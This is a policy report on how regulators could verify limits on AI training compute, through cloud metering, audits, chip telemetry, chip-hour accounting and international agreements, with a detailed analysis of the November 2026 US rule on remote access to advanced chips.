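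Heim and Egan also describe private set intersection, which lets providers compare records directly. Two providers encrypt their customer lists in a form that lets them find the names on both lists without revealing the rest. A provider would learn that a customer close to the threshold was also a heavy user elsewhere. The method depends on good identity checks, because a developer using a different name with each provider wouldn't match.

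The comparison would also have to start early. Heim and Egan recommend warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, but the developer in the example uses only 40% at each provider, so a comparison triggered by the first warning would never take place.

### Providers in other countries

A national ledger misses any use that foreign providers don't report. If provider C were abroad and outside the scheme, the ledger would show 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer would appear to comply. Heim and Egan expected that strict rules in one country would push some customers towards less regulated countries, and that American cloud companies might move ownership of their overseas data centres to foreign firms. They suggested collecting figures every six months on how much compute providers supply to each region. A sudden rise could reveal that customers from one country were splitting their work, but not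 which customers.

Governments willing to cooperate would face legal obstacles too. Heim and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they protected Europeans' privacy too weakly. They suggest, as one solution, that American providers report a European customer to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information with the US government. To enforce a cap, the two governments would need to exchange at least the customer's identity and running total of compute.

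Countries that don't want to cooperate need another incentive. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" that would supply advanced chips only to countries that oversee their compute providers, much as access to American banks depends on following rules against money laundering. This would work only while club members controlled the supply of the best chips, and American chipmakers could lose sales. It would also have little effect on chips that non-members already had.

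## When the developer owns the machines

When a developer rents its machines, a regulator can compare the developer's declaration with another company's meter readings. A developer with its own data centre supplies both the declaration and the readings, so a match shows only that the company is consistent.

A cloud provider that trains its own models has the same problem when it meters its own AI team. The staff who measure compute use and the staff who want more compute work for the same executives, and a low reading could save a training run that took months to plan. The provider has a reason not to under-record an outside customer's use, because it bills for what it records, but it may not bill an internal team at all. Erben and colleagues accept that cloud providers' data is less valuable as a check when the provider and the developer are closely integrated or part of the same company.

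A provider might also be stricter with competitors than with itself. Google, for instance, rents machines to other AI developers and trains its own Gemini models.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI reports that in 2026 two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, still mostly rent computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The other large developers mostly use chips that they or their parent companies own.

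| Developer | Who owns most of the chips it uses | Does a separate company keep records? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Yes |
| Anthropic | Cloud companies | Yes, for most of its use |
| Google DeepMind | Presumably Google | No |
| Meta | Presumably Meta | No |
| xAI | xAI | No |

The split between owned and rented capacity may change. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's TPU chips in 2026, and cloud providers may not meter those. Public estimates also don't appear to show how much rented capacity is in dedicated clusters, which a cloud company owns but only one customer uses. That customer may control so much of the software that the provider sees little beyond power and network traffic.

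Concentrated ownership helps a regulator. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, that many chips would reach the 5 × 10^25 FLOP cap from the earlier examples in about 21 hours.

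It can also be difficult to decide which company compute belongs to. Cloud companies use some of their machines to sell access to a developer's models, and the developer may be unable to redirect those machines to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that how this compute is treated may change its estimates by around 10% to 25%. A cap on a company's total compute would need a rule for how to count these machines.

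### Checking a company's own figures

Six measures could make up for the lack of a second company. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they intrude on the developer's operations.

| Measure | What it can show | What it exposes | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed company reports | Whether the company's figures fit together | Size of the run, chips and energy used | Yes, but nobody independently checks them |
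| Whistleblower protection | A breach that staff know about | Little, if the questions are narrow | Yes |
| Outside auditors | Whether machines and records match the declaration | Site layout, equipment and internal records | Ordinary inspections, yes; the most thorough audits, no |
| Power and site monitoring | Whether a site is too small or too idle for a large run | The site's capacity and busy periods | Yes, as a rough check |
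| Independent meters | Approximately how much the chips were working | Detailed patterns of power use or network traffic | Sensors do; a complete system doesn't |
| Chips that sign their own records | How much each chip computed | Whatever the chip is set to report | Only some of the parts |

**Company reports.** The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy use. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing three estimates of training compute, based on the hardware, the model and energy use. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation, but that threshold is far too loose for enforcing a cap. The company also supplies the inputs to all three estimates. If it used 10,000 chips and reported 5,000, it could halve the token count and energy use it reports, and the estimates would agree. Having an executive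 sign the report makes lying punishable but doesn't make the lie easier to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

**Whistleblowers.** A developer would need accomplices to fake that many records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably left out people such as data-centre maintenance staff. The paper suggests letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the regulator. An engineer who knows that a run took 90 days can recognise a false report of 45 days only if they know what the company declared.

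Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to silence them. European whistleblower law already covers breaches of the AI Act. But a company could restrict a secret training run to a few carefully chosen people, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering. The absence of whistleblowers is therefore only weak evidence of compliance.

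Outside auditors can count the accelerators, compare the number with purchase records and look for cables that bypass a meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as possible now. It also describes a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's creators say the highest levels aren't yet feasible.

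How often auditors need to visit depends on the size of the site. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s take 146 days to reach the example cap, so quarterly visits would catch the run in progress. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about 15 days, and even monthly visits might miss it. Auditors need records that cover the time between visits.

**Power and site monitoring.** Electricity meters provide such a record, and most large sites already have them. But even a fairly large job can be hard to notice in a reading for a whole site. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is 1.5% of the load of a 10-megawatt data centre. The April survey found no published false-alarm rates for recognising training from power use, and without them a regulator can't tell how much to rely on a reading.

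**Independent meters.** An enforcer could instead fit its own sensors to each rack, server or chip. Baker and colleagues consider this the best way to adapt existing hardware, because the sensors can come from a different supplier and be designed to prioritize security over speed. Precise readings might need one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

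The developer also has to trust the sensor, since a power meter could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides examine, keeping the sensors off the internet, and letting the developer take apart random samples. They also discuss network taps, which record some of the data passing between chips. Taps could show much more about a job than power readings, but they copy part of its content and work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key.

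### Three requirements for a trustworthy reading

An H100's built-in counters for operations and memory use might be the cheapest meter, but they aren't good enough in their current form. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that these counters exist for debugging and the user can reset them.

So the first requirement is a reading that the operator can't alter. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that feed a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Saving the value takes time and wears out the memory, so the chip might do it only once an hour. In that hour, 10,000 H100s could perform at most 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.07% of the example cap. A single power cut would therefore hide little computation, but an operator who cut the power every 59 minutes could hide almost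 the whole run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the final value, or a rule that rounds the count up at each restart.

The reading then has to reach the regulator unchanged, which requires a digital signature. The chip generates two linked keys and keeps one secret. The regulator registers the other before measurements begin. The chip signs each reading with the secret key, and the regulator checks the signature with the registered key. If anyone changes 40 units to 30 on the way, the check fails. But anyone who extracts the secret key can sign false readings.

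A valid signature shows where a reading came from, but the reading can still be false if the operator has corrupted the counter. The operator can also withhold reports. A running total helps with this, because if a chip reports 100 units on Monday and 180 on Wednesday, the operator can't hide the 80 units in between by withholding Tuesday's report. The regulator still needs a list of the chips that should be reporting, or the operator could leave some out.

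The third requirement is verified monitoring software, because software controls which counter the chip reads and what it sends. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. The chipmaker usually gives that approval, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer this power to the enforcer. The chip can also send a signed record of the software it has loaded, which the regulator can compare with the approved version.

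All three depend on security that has often failed. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing technologies in 2024, according to Baker and colleagues. The developer also has the chips in its own building, with years to experiment on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that since no chip will be tamper-proof, the practical goal is to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do. That means sealed enclosures and random checks of the seals.

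The hardware would also take years to arrive. The April survey cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment, or 5.5 to eight years in total. Replacing chips sooner would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

### Declared runs and undeclared runs

If the telemetry is sound, the regulator can check a company's report of a 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP run against the readings from the machines involved. But the company may have trained another model without reporting it. Erben and colleagues treat checking reported runs and detecting unreported ones as separate problems. Baker and colleagues further divide unreported runs into those on machines the regulator knows about and those on machines it doesn't.

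| Claim | How it could be false | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The declared run used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | The run used more | Meters, or repeating samples of the work |
| The company's known machines did nothing else of that size | They also ran a secret job | Accounting for all their chip-hours |
| The company has no other machines | It has a hidden cluster | Chip sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers |

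A company that wants to cheat will choose whichever claim the regulator tests least well, so better meters add little if nobody is looking for hidden clusters. The company could also split the violation between known and hidden machines, so Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each search. With the example cap, the regulator would look for 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work on the known machines and the same amount on hidden ones.

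Erben and colleagues describe one test that doesn't require access to any machines. A regulator could estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, since models trained with more compute generally do better, and use the estimate to choose models for a spot check. But a developer with good algorithms could easily appear to have exceeded the limit when it hadn't.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

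A company can give indirect evidence that it has not carried out a secret training run by showing how it used its chips. If declared jobs and idle time account for nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run.

Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100s, which supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. It declares a single run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and says the run took every hour, which implies 40% utilization. If the company had actually reached 60%, the run would have taken only 14.4 million chip-hours. The other 7.2 million would have been enough for a secret job of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

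To close this gap, Baker and colleagues would credit each declared job only with the time it would take if the company ran it efficiently:

Chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × best achievable utilization)

If the best achievable utilization is 60%, the declared run accounts for two-thirds of the chip-hours. Using 60% protects the regulator, but an honest company that ran at 40% can't explain the other 7.2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the utilization figure on what similar jobs achieve in practice and helping companies reach it, possibly with compensation.

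The enforcer has two alternatives. It could estimate total operations from power readings and compare them with the declared operations. But chips recalculate intermediate results, and if this adds a third to the operations, a declaration based on the model formula will omit a quarter of the measured total. Or the enforcer could check whether each chip's power and traffic patterns match its declared job. A company might defeat this check by running the job in fewer hours while preserving the pattern, though nobody yet knows how practical that is.

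The argument also gets harder as companies get bigger. At 60% utilization, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 23.4 million chip-hours.

| H100s the company owns | Chip-hours in a year | Share needed for the forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 million | 27% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 2.7% |
| 1.7 million | 14.9 billion | 0.16% |

An enforcer that could account for 95% of chip-hours would rule out the run at the first company but not at the other two. In Nvidia's tests, the errors on individual jobs largely cancelled out when averaged, but a company hiding a run would make sure its errors all went in the same direction, so they would not cancel out.

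The missing hours can't be scattered, though, because the forbidden run needs about 10,800 chips working together to finish in 90 days. An enforcer could therefore check each cluster separately for large blocks of unexplained time and ignore spare minutes spread across 1.7 million chips. Training methods that need less communication between chips weaken this check, because the blocks can be smaller and further apart.

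The argument works only if the declared jobs really happened, since a company could otherwise invent jobs to explain the missing hours. Baker and colleagues propose having trusted machines repeat random pieces of the declared work and check whether the results match. This raises a more basic difficulty for a scheme that avoids reading workloads, because those machines need the code, data and weights. No inspector has to see these, but the workload leaves the developer's exclusive control.

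In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart say that even after workloads have been classified, the final step of concluding that too little computing time remains to exceed the limit is far from trivial. Baker and colleagues think external sensors suit rules under which a small fraction of undeclared compute does no great harm. The same fraction becomes more dangerous every year as algorithms improve and companies buy more chips.

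### Machines the regulator doesn't know about

Accounting for the chips on a company's list doesn't reveal any that are missing from it. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how incomplete a public list would be. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million more to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the total, although Epoch AI wasn't trying to find every site.

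Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, partly because the cooling equipment is visible, but they may miss smaller ones. A site just under that size could still reach the example cap in about five months.

Governments could do better than public researchers. They can require chipmakers to report large sales, and new chips are easier to follow than old ones because only a few companies make the most advanced parts. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could keep new chips under control even as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. They expect the search for existing hidden machines to fail first.

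### Agreements between governments

A national regulator can send in the police, but under an international agreement, the government that should be enforcing the rule may be helping the developer break it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. The two countries would also be free to verify each other's compliance independently.

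Baker and colleagues identify six "layers" of verification for agreements of this kind: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each could test both declared and undeclared use, so a government that defeated one would still face the other five. The layers also reinforce one another. For example, a government would need engineers to sabotage a chip's security, and those engineers might disclose it. The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. Governments could probably evade the three technical ones until researchers solve many of the problems above.

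But more monitoring may not make an agreement easier to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the failed 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check might also spy. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

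Daley considers a US–Chinese agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, which is less demanding than a cap. To check a run, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect and how heavily they are used. The same facts reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. A country that fears this will provide less data. Its rival then doubts its compliance more and asks for more access, which makes the first country more fearful. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that finds hidden training runs in the data can also find other secrets.

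Verification researchers had anticipated much of this. O'Gara and colleagues propose monitoring only the largest systems and having chips enforce some rules, so that less data leaves the site. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" for the most sensitive checks. The enforcer would supply and guard the computers, and the developer would control what left the building, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". Nobody has built one for this purpose, but the UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined on a pilot that ran confidential safety tests using security features in existing chips.

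Others would accept more intrusion to use simpler technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for devices that don't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, although some would need major investment in equipment.

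These proposals would reduce the leakage, but an enforcer who can keep asking pass-or-fail questions would still learn something. Ten questions about whether a total exceeds a chosen level would locate it to within about a thousandth of the possible range. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, a property he calls "filterability". He accepts that no such safeguard can stop an intelligence agency from combining the answers with satellite images, hiring records and chip shipments. The objection is weaker for a national cap, where the regulator isn't a military rival, though a developer would still worry about leaks to competitors.

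How much doubt to tolerate is a political decision, and opponents of an agreement can always demand more certainty. As a partial remedy, Daley suggests testing monitoring systems jointly before negotiating positions become fixed, to measure what the systems detect and what information they leak. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

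## A limit in force: the US rule on rented computing power

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US government licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

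Since 2022, US export controls have made it difficult for Chinese companies to buy the best AI chips. But data centres in Southeast Asia could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese developers, as Pak reported in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (2026). According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing controls this way.

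The rule restricts trade with particular countries and places no limit on American developers. It is still the closest thing in force to a compute cap without content inspection, because it relies on chip counts and ownership records and does not even require metering jobs.

### Twelve million TPP

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, companies from certain places access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These places are Macau and the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

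TPP stands for total processing performance, the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) defines it as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP, so the formula amounts to:

TPP = peak FLOP/s, in trillions × bits per operation

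An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 15,832. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is twice as fast, but each operation has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. Unlike with a FLOP count, an enforcer therefore doesn't need to know which number format the customer uses.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips. At 15,832 TPP each, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. The table uses National Law Review's figures for other hardware.

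| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that exceeds the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 despite its larger memory, because TPP measures only arithmetic. Many weaker chips don't count. BIS already used TPP to decide which chips to control. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* gives the main cutoff as 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high enough performance per unit of area.

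### A cap on capacity

The rule doesn't limit total computation over time. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, slightly less than the European threshold for a model with systemic risk.

| Total computation | Time needed by 758 H100s at 40% utilization |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 years |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.3 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years |

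The rule therefore caps capacity. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for a decade without exceeding the limit. Renting 10,000 for a single day would exceed it, although at 40% utilization those chips could perform only about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than the 750 would perform in two weeks.

The US rule's threshold corresponds to a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is between the licensing thresholds proposed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

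BIS can license capacity above the limit. It will review applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't list the factors BIS will consider. The limit would be close to a reporting threshold if BIS approved most applications, and a strict cap if it refused them. BIS can also leave applications undecided. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned all the applications without action.

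It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers from the listed countries combined. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) applies it to the access that companies from those countries receive at a data centre, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) applies it to the access provided to "a" company from those countries. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, the supplier would need a licence on the first reading but not on the second.

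### Checking the customer's customers

Suppose a supplier wants to sell servers to a data centre in Japan. Before the sale, it must ask what the data centre knows about its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The supplier must keep records of the answers and be able to show them to BIS.

The data centre replies that it rents 500 H100s to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company and 400 to a Singaporean company whose ultimate parent is also Chinese. Both customers fall under the rule because it applies based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered as well as where the customer is. Together they have access to 14.2 million TPP, so on WilmerHale's reading the supplier needs a licence. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted the ownership checks to prevent evasion through restructurings and spinoffs.

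The rule settles one difficulty with combining accounts because it uses the ultimate parent, but minority stakes remain hard to handle. Ownership checks might flag a Singaporean company with a large Chinese shareholder even though it has no Chinese parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restriction more broadly, as also covering customers owned or controlled by people or companies from the listed countries.

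An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing 1,000 H100s between two connected buildings. Katten explains that the count covers sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole", even if the connection is only digital.

The rule is weaker when a customer uses several independent operators. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, it would have 7,000 chips without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Running one training job across all ten might count as linking them, but an operator that saw only its own 700 chips might not know about the others. The rule doesn't appear to create a shared ledger for adding up a customer's chips across operators.

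The supplier's duty depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Normally this could tempt a supplier to ask few questions. Under the new rule, if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. A data centre that gives a plausible false answer could still do better than one that refuses to answer.

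**Changes after the sale.** If the supplier doesn't need a licence, it must warn the data centre that a later change of use may require one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. If the Japanese data centre later rented another 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS would treat the change as a transfer of the chips, even though they hadn't moved. The data centre's operator would then have to obtain a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

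**Existing services.** Data centres already providing this much access have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Ninety days is short compared with the rental contracts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described in May, many of which run for five to seven years.

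BIS's main leverage over a foreign operator is therefore its need for more chips.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the first five countries, buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. The reports must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the quantity and the TPP. BIS could use them to build a partial register of who has how much computing power, which would help it find the machines that customers later rent.

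### What the chips are for

Counting chips is enough to apply the 12-million threshold, but some provisions depend on what the chips are doing. The main one is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as the videos in a social media feed. The exemption covers only systems designed and used exclusively for that purpose, excludes systems that generate new content, and requires a filing with BIS.

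A cluster has the same TPP whether it ranks videos or trains a language model. A customer could use it for recommendations during the day and for training at night without changing the ownership records. Telemetry might help in some cases, but detecting training wouldn't show whether the customer was training a language model, because recommender systems have to be trained too. To verify exclusive use, BIS would have to rely on the customer's account of its work or inspect the work itself.

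This exemption could cover a large share of the rented chips. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Such a company has a use for recommender systems but also an interest in training other models. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told ChinaTalk that a broad interpretation could create a very large loophole.

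Purpose also matters when a permitted customer works for a restricted one, because the rule covers customers that train or provide models for companies from the listed countries. For instance, a Singaporean developer with 1,000 H100s could train a model for itself, but if it did the same work under contract to a Chinese company, the rule would cover those chips. To tell the two cases apart, an enforcer would need the contract or other evidence of who was to receive the model.

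### Earlier attempts

The US government had tried several times to deal with rented compute. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed the reporting rules for cloud companies that President Biden's 2023 order had called for, along with identity checks on foreign customers.

A year later, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, limited chip exports. Many countries would have received a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That equals about 49,900 H100s, and governments that made security commitments could get up to twice as many. Small buyers could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

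The November threshold is less than half that small-buyer allowance, but the two measure different things. The Diffusion Rule counted the chips a customer imported in a year, regardless of who used them later, while the new rule counts the computing capacity that particular users can access, including on chips that arrived years ago.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it. When it dropped enforcement, BIS also warned suppliers about cloud services. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that supplying a cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers would count as a warning sign of possible use for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning set no limit on capacity.

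The House of Representatives has twice passed versions of the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The first passed in 2024 and the second on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill has not become law.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS's support for that bill now makes its own rule harder to defend. WilmerHale points out that BIS had advised cloud companies that the export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS then backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a change in the law, but in the November rule it claims much of the same power without one.

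In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It relies partly on a 2023 rule covering chips exported to other countries "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says the 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's computing power.

The 50% test can apply where the new threshold doesn't, and vice versa. If a Chinese company used 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, it would be using less than 12 million TPP but more than half the total. If it used 1,000 out of 100,000, it would exceed the TPP threshold while using only 1% of the site's chips.

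BIS's interpretation means that some rentals were illegal for three years while many people in the industry thought they were allowed. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention rented compute. As recently as May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment described such rentals as "perfectly legal". That month, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement covered Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But exporting a chip to a subsidiary is different from renting the subsidiary time on a chip that someone else owns. BIS now says that companies that broke the 2023 rule should report themselves.

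The rule is probably easiest to defend when a supplier ships chips knowing how the buyer will use them, since export controls have long depended on the end use of goods. It looks harder to defend when BIS treats a new rental contract as a transfer of chips that stay in the same building. WilmerHale also finds the 90-day provision unclear. The provision applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing power, but the rule doesn't define "significant" or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

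### Data centres inside the United States

A Chinese company can still rent more than 758 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new rule. The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in an American data centre has not been exported. The rule does apply to companies operating data centres abroad, even if they have American headquarters.

ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* calls this the "Northern Virginia problem" and warns that Chinese customers could move their rentals from Johor to the Washington suburbs. American authorities can inspect chips more easily in the United States, but that doesn't reduce the computing power available to the customer.

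ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this point. A clarification may not be enough, because the rule rests on the movement or use of goods abroad. If BIS was right when it advised earlier that renting out capacity sends nothing to the user, it has little basis for controlling rentals in the United States. A law such as the Remote Access Security Act, which addresses remote access directly, could provide that basis.

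### Enforcement

BIS can impose much larger penalties than California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed on cluster operators. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports of chipmaking equipment, which BIS described as the legal maximum of twice the transaction's value. For a shipment of 758 H100s at $30,000 each, a penalty of twice the value would be about $45 million. Renting out those chips continuously at $3.93 per chip per hour would bring in about $26 million a year, so the penalty would equal about 21 months of rental revenue.

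Large penalties matter only if BIS finds violations and pursues them. ChinaTalk cites Megaspeed, an intermediary that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation in the United States. A data centre could check its direct customer and still miss a Chinese company further along the chain.

Political support for the rule is also in doubt. BIS said the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. About a week after the release, President Trump pressed Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, who had resigned over a scandal involving Megaspeed. ChinaTalk is now unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, although its *Jensen Returns* reported that the department did add Megaspeed to its Entity List of restricted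 companies.

The number of sites to check may be manageable. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. BIS expects only about 100 additional licence applications a year. But licence processing has slowed in recent years, and customers could spread to smaller sites if BIS concentrated on the three largest.

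### The effect on Chinese developers

Estimates of how much China relies on rented chips vary widely. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that rented chips supplied more than a third of China's AI computing power, then lowered the figure to about a fifth in November using a new model. Rented chips matter more for advanced training because they tend to be in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power China can use for frontier models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

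In the same model, the rule delays China in reaching a given level of frontier computing power. By the end of 2028, the estimated delay is slightly more than a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops. If this relationship holds for larger shares, stopping half would delay China by five or six months.

The delay in model capability would probably be shorter than this delay in computing power. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers can learn from others' existing models, train their own models to imitate them, or possibly obtain stolen weights. They would still need chips to serve those models to many users. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and the share that the rule will stop is the largest unknown in the model.

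Chinese chipmakers could replace some of the lost capacity. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the rule would raise costs and slow innovation at Chinese AI companies but help domestic chipmakers by leaving them the whole Chinese market. The technology analyst Paul Triolo said that Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's chips and that domestic producers couldn't meet demand, though this could start to change in 2027.
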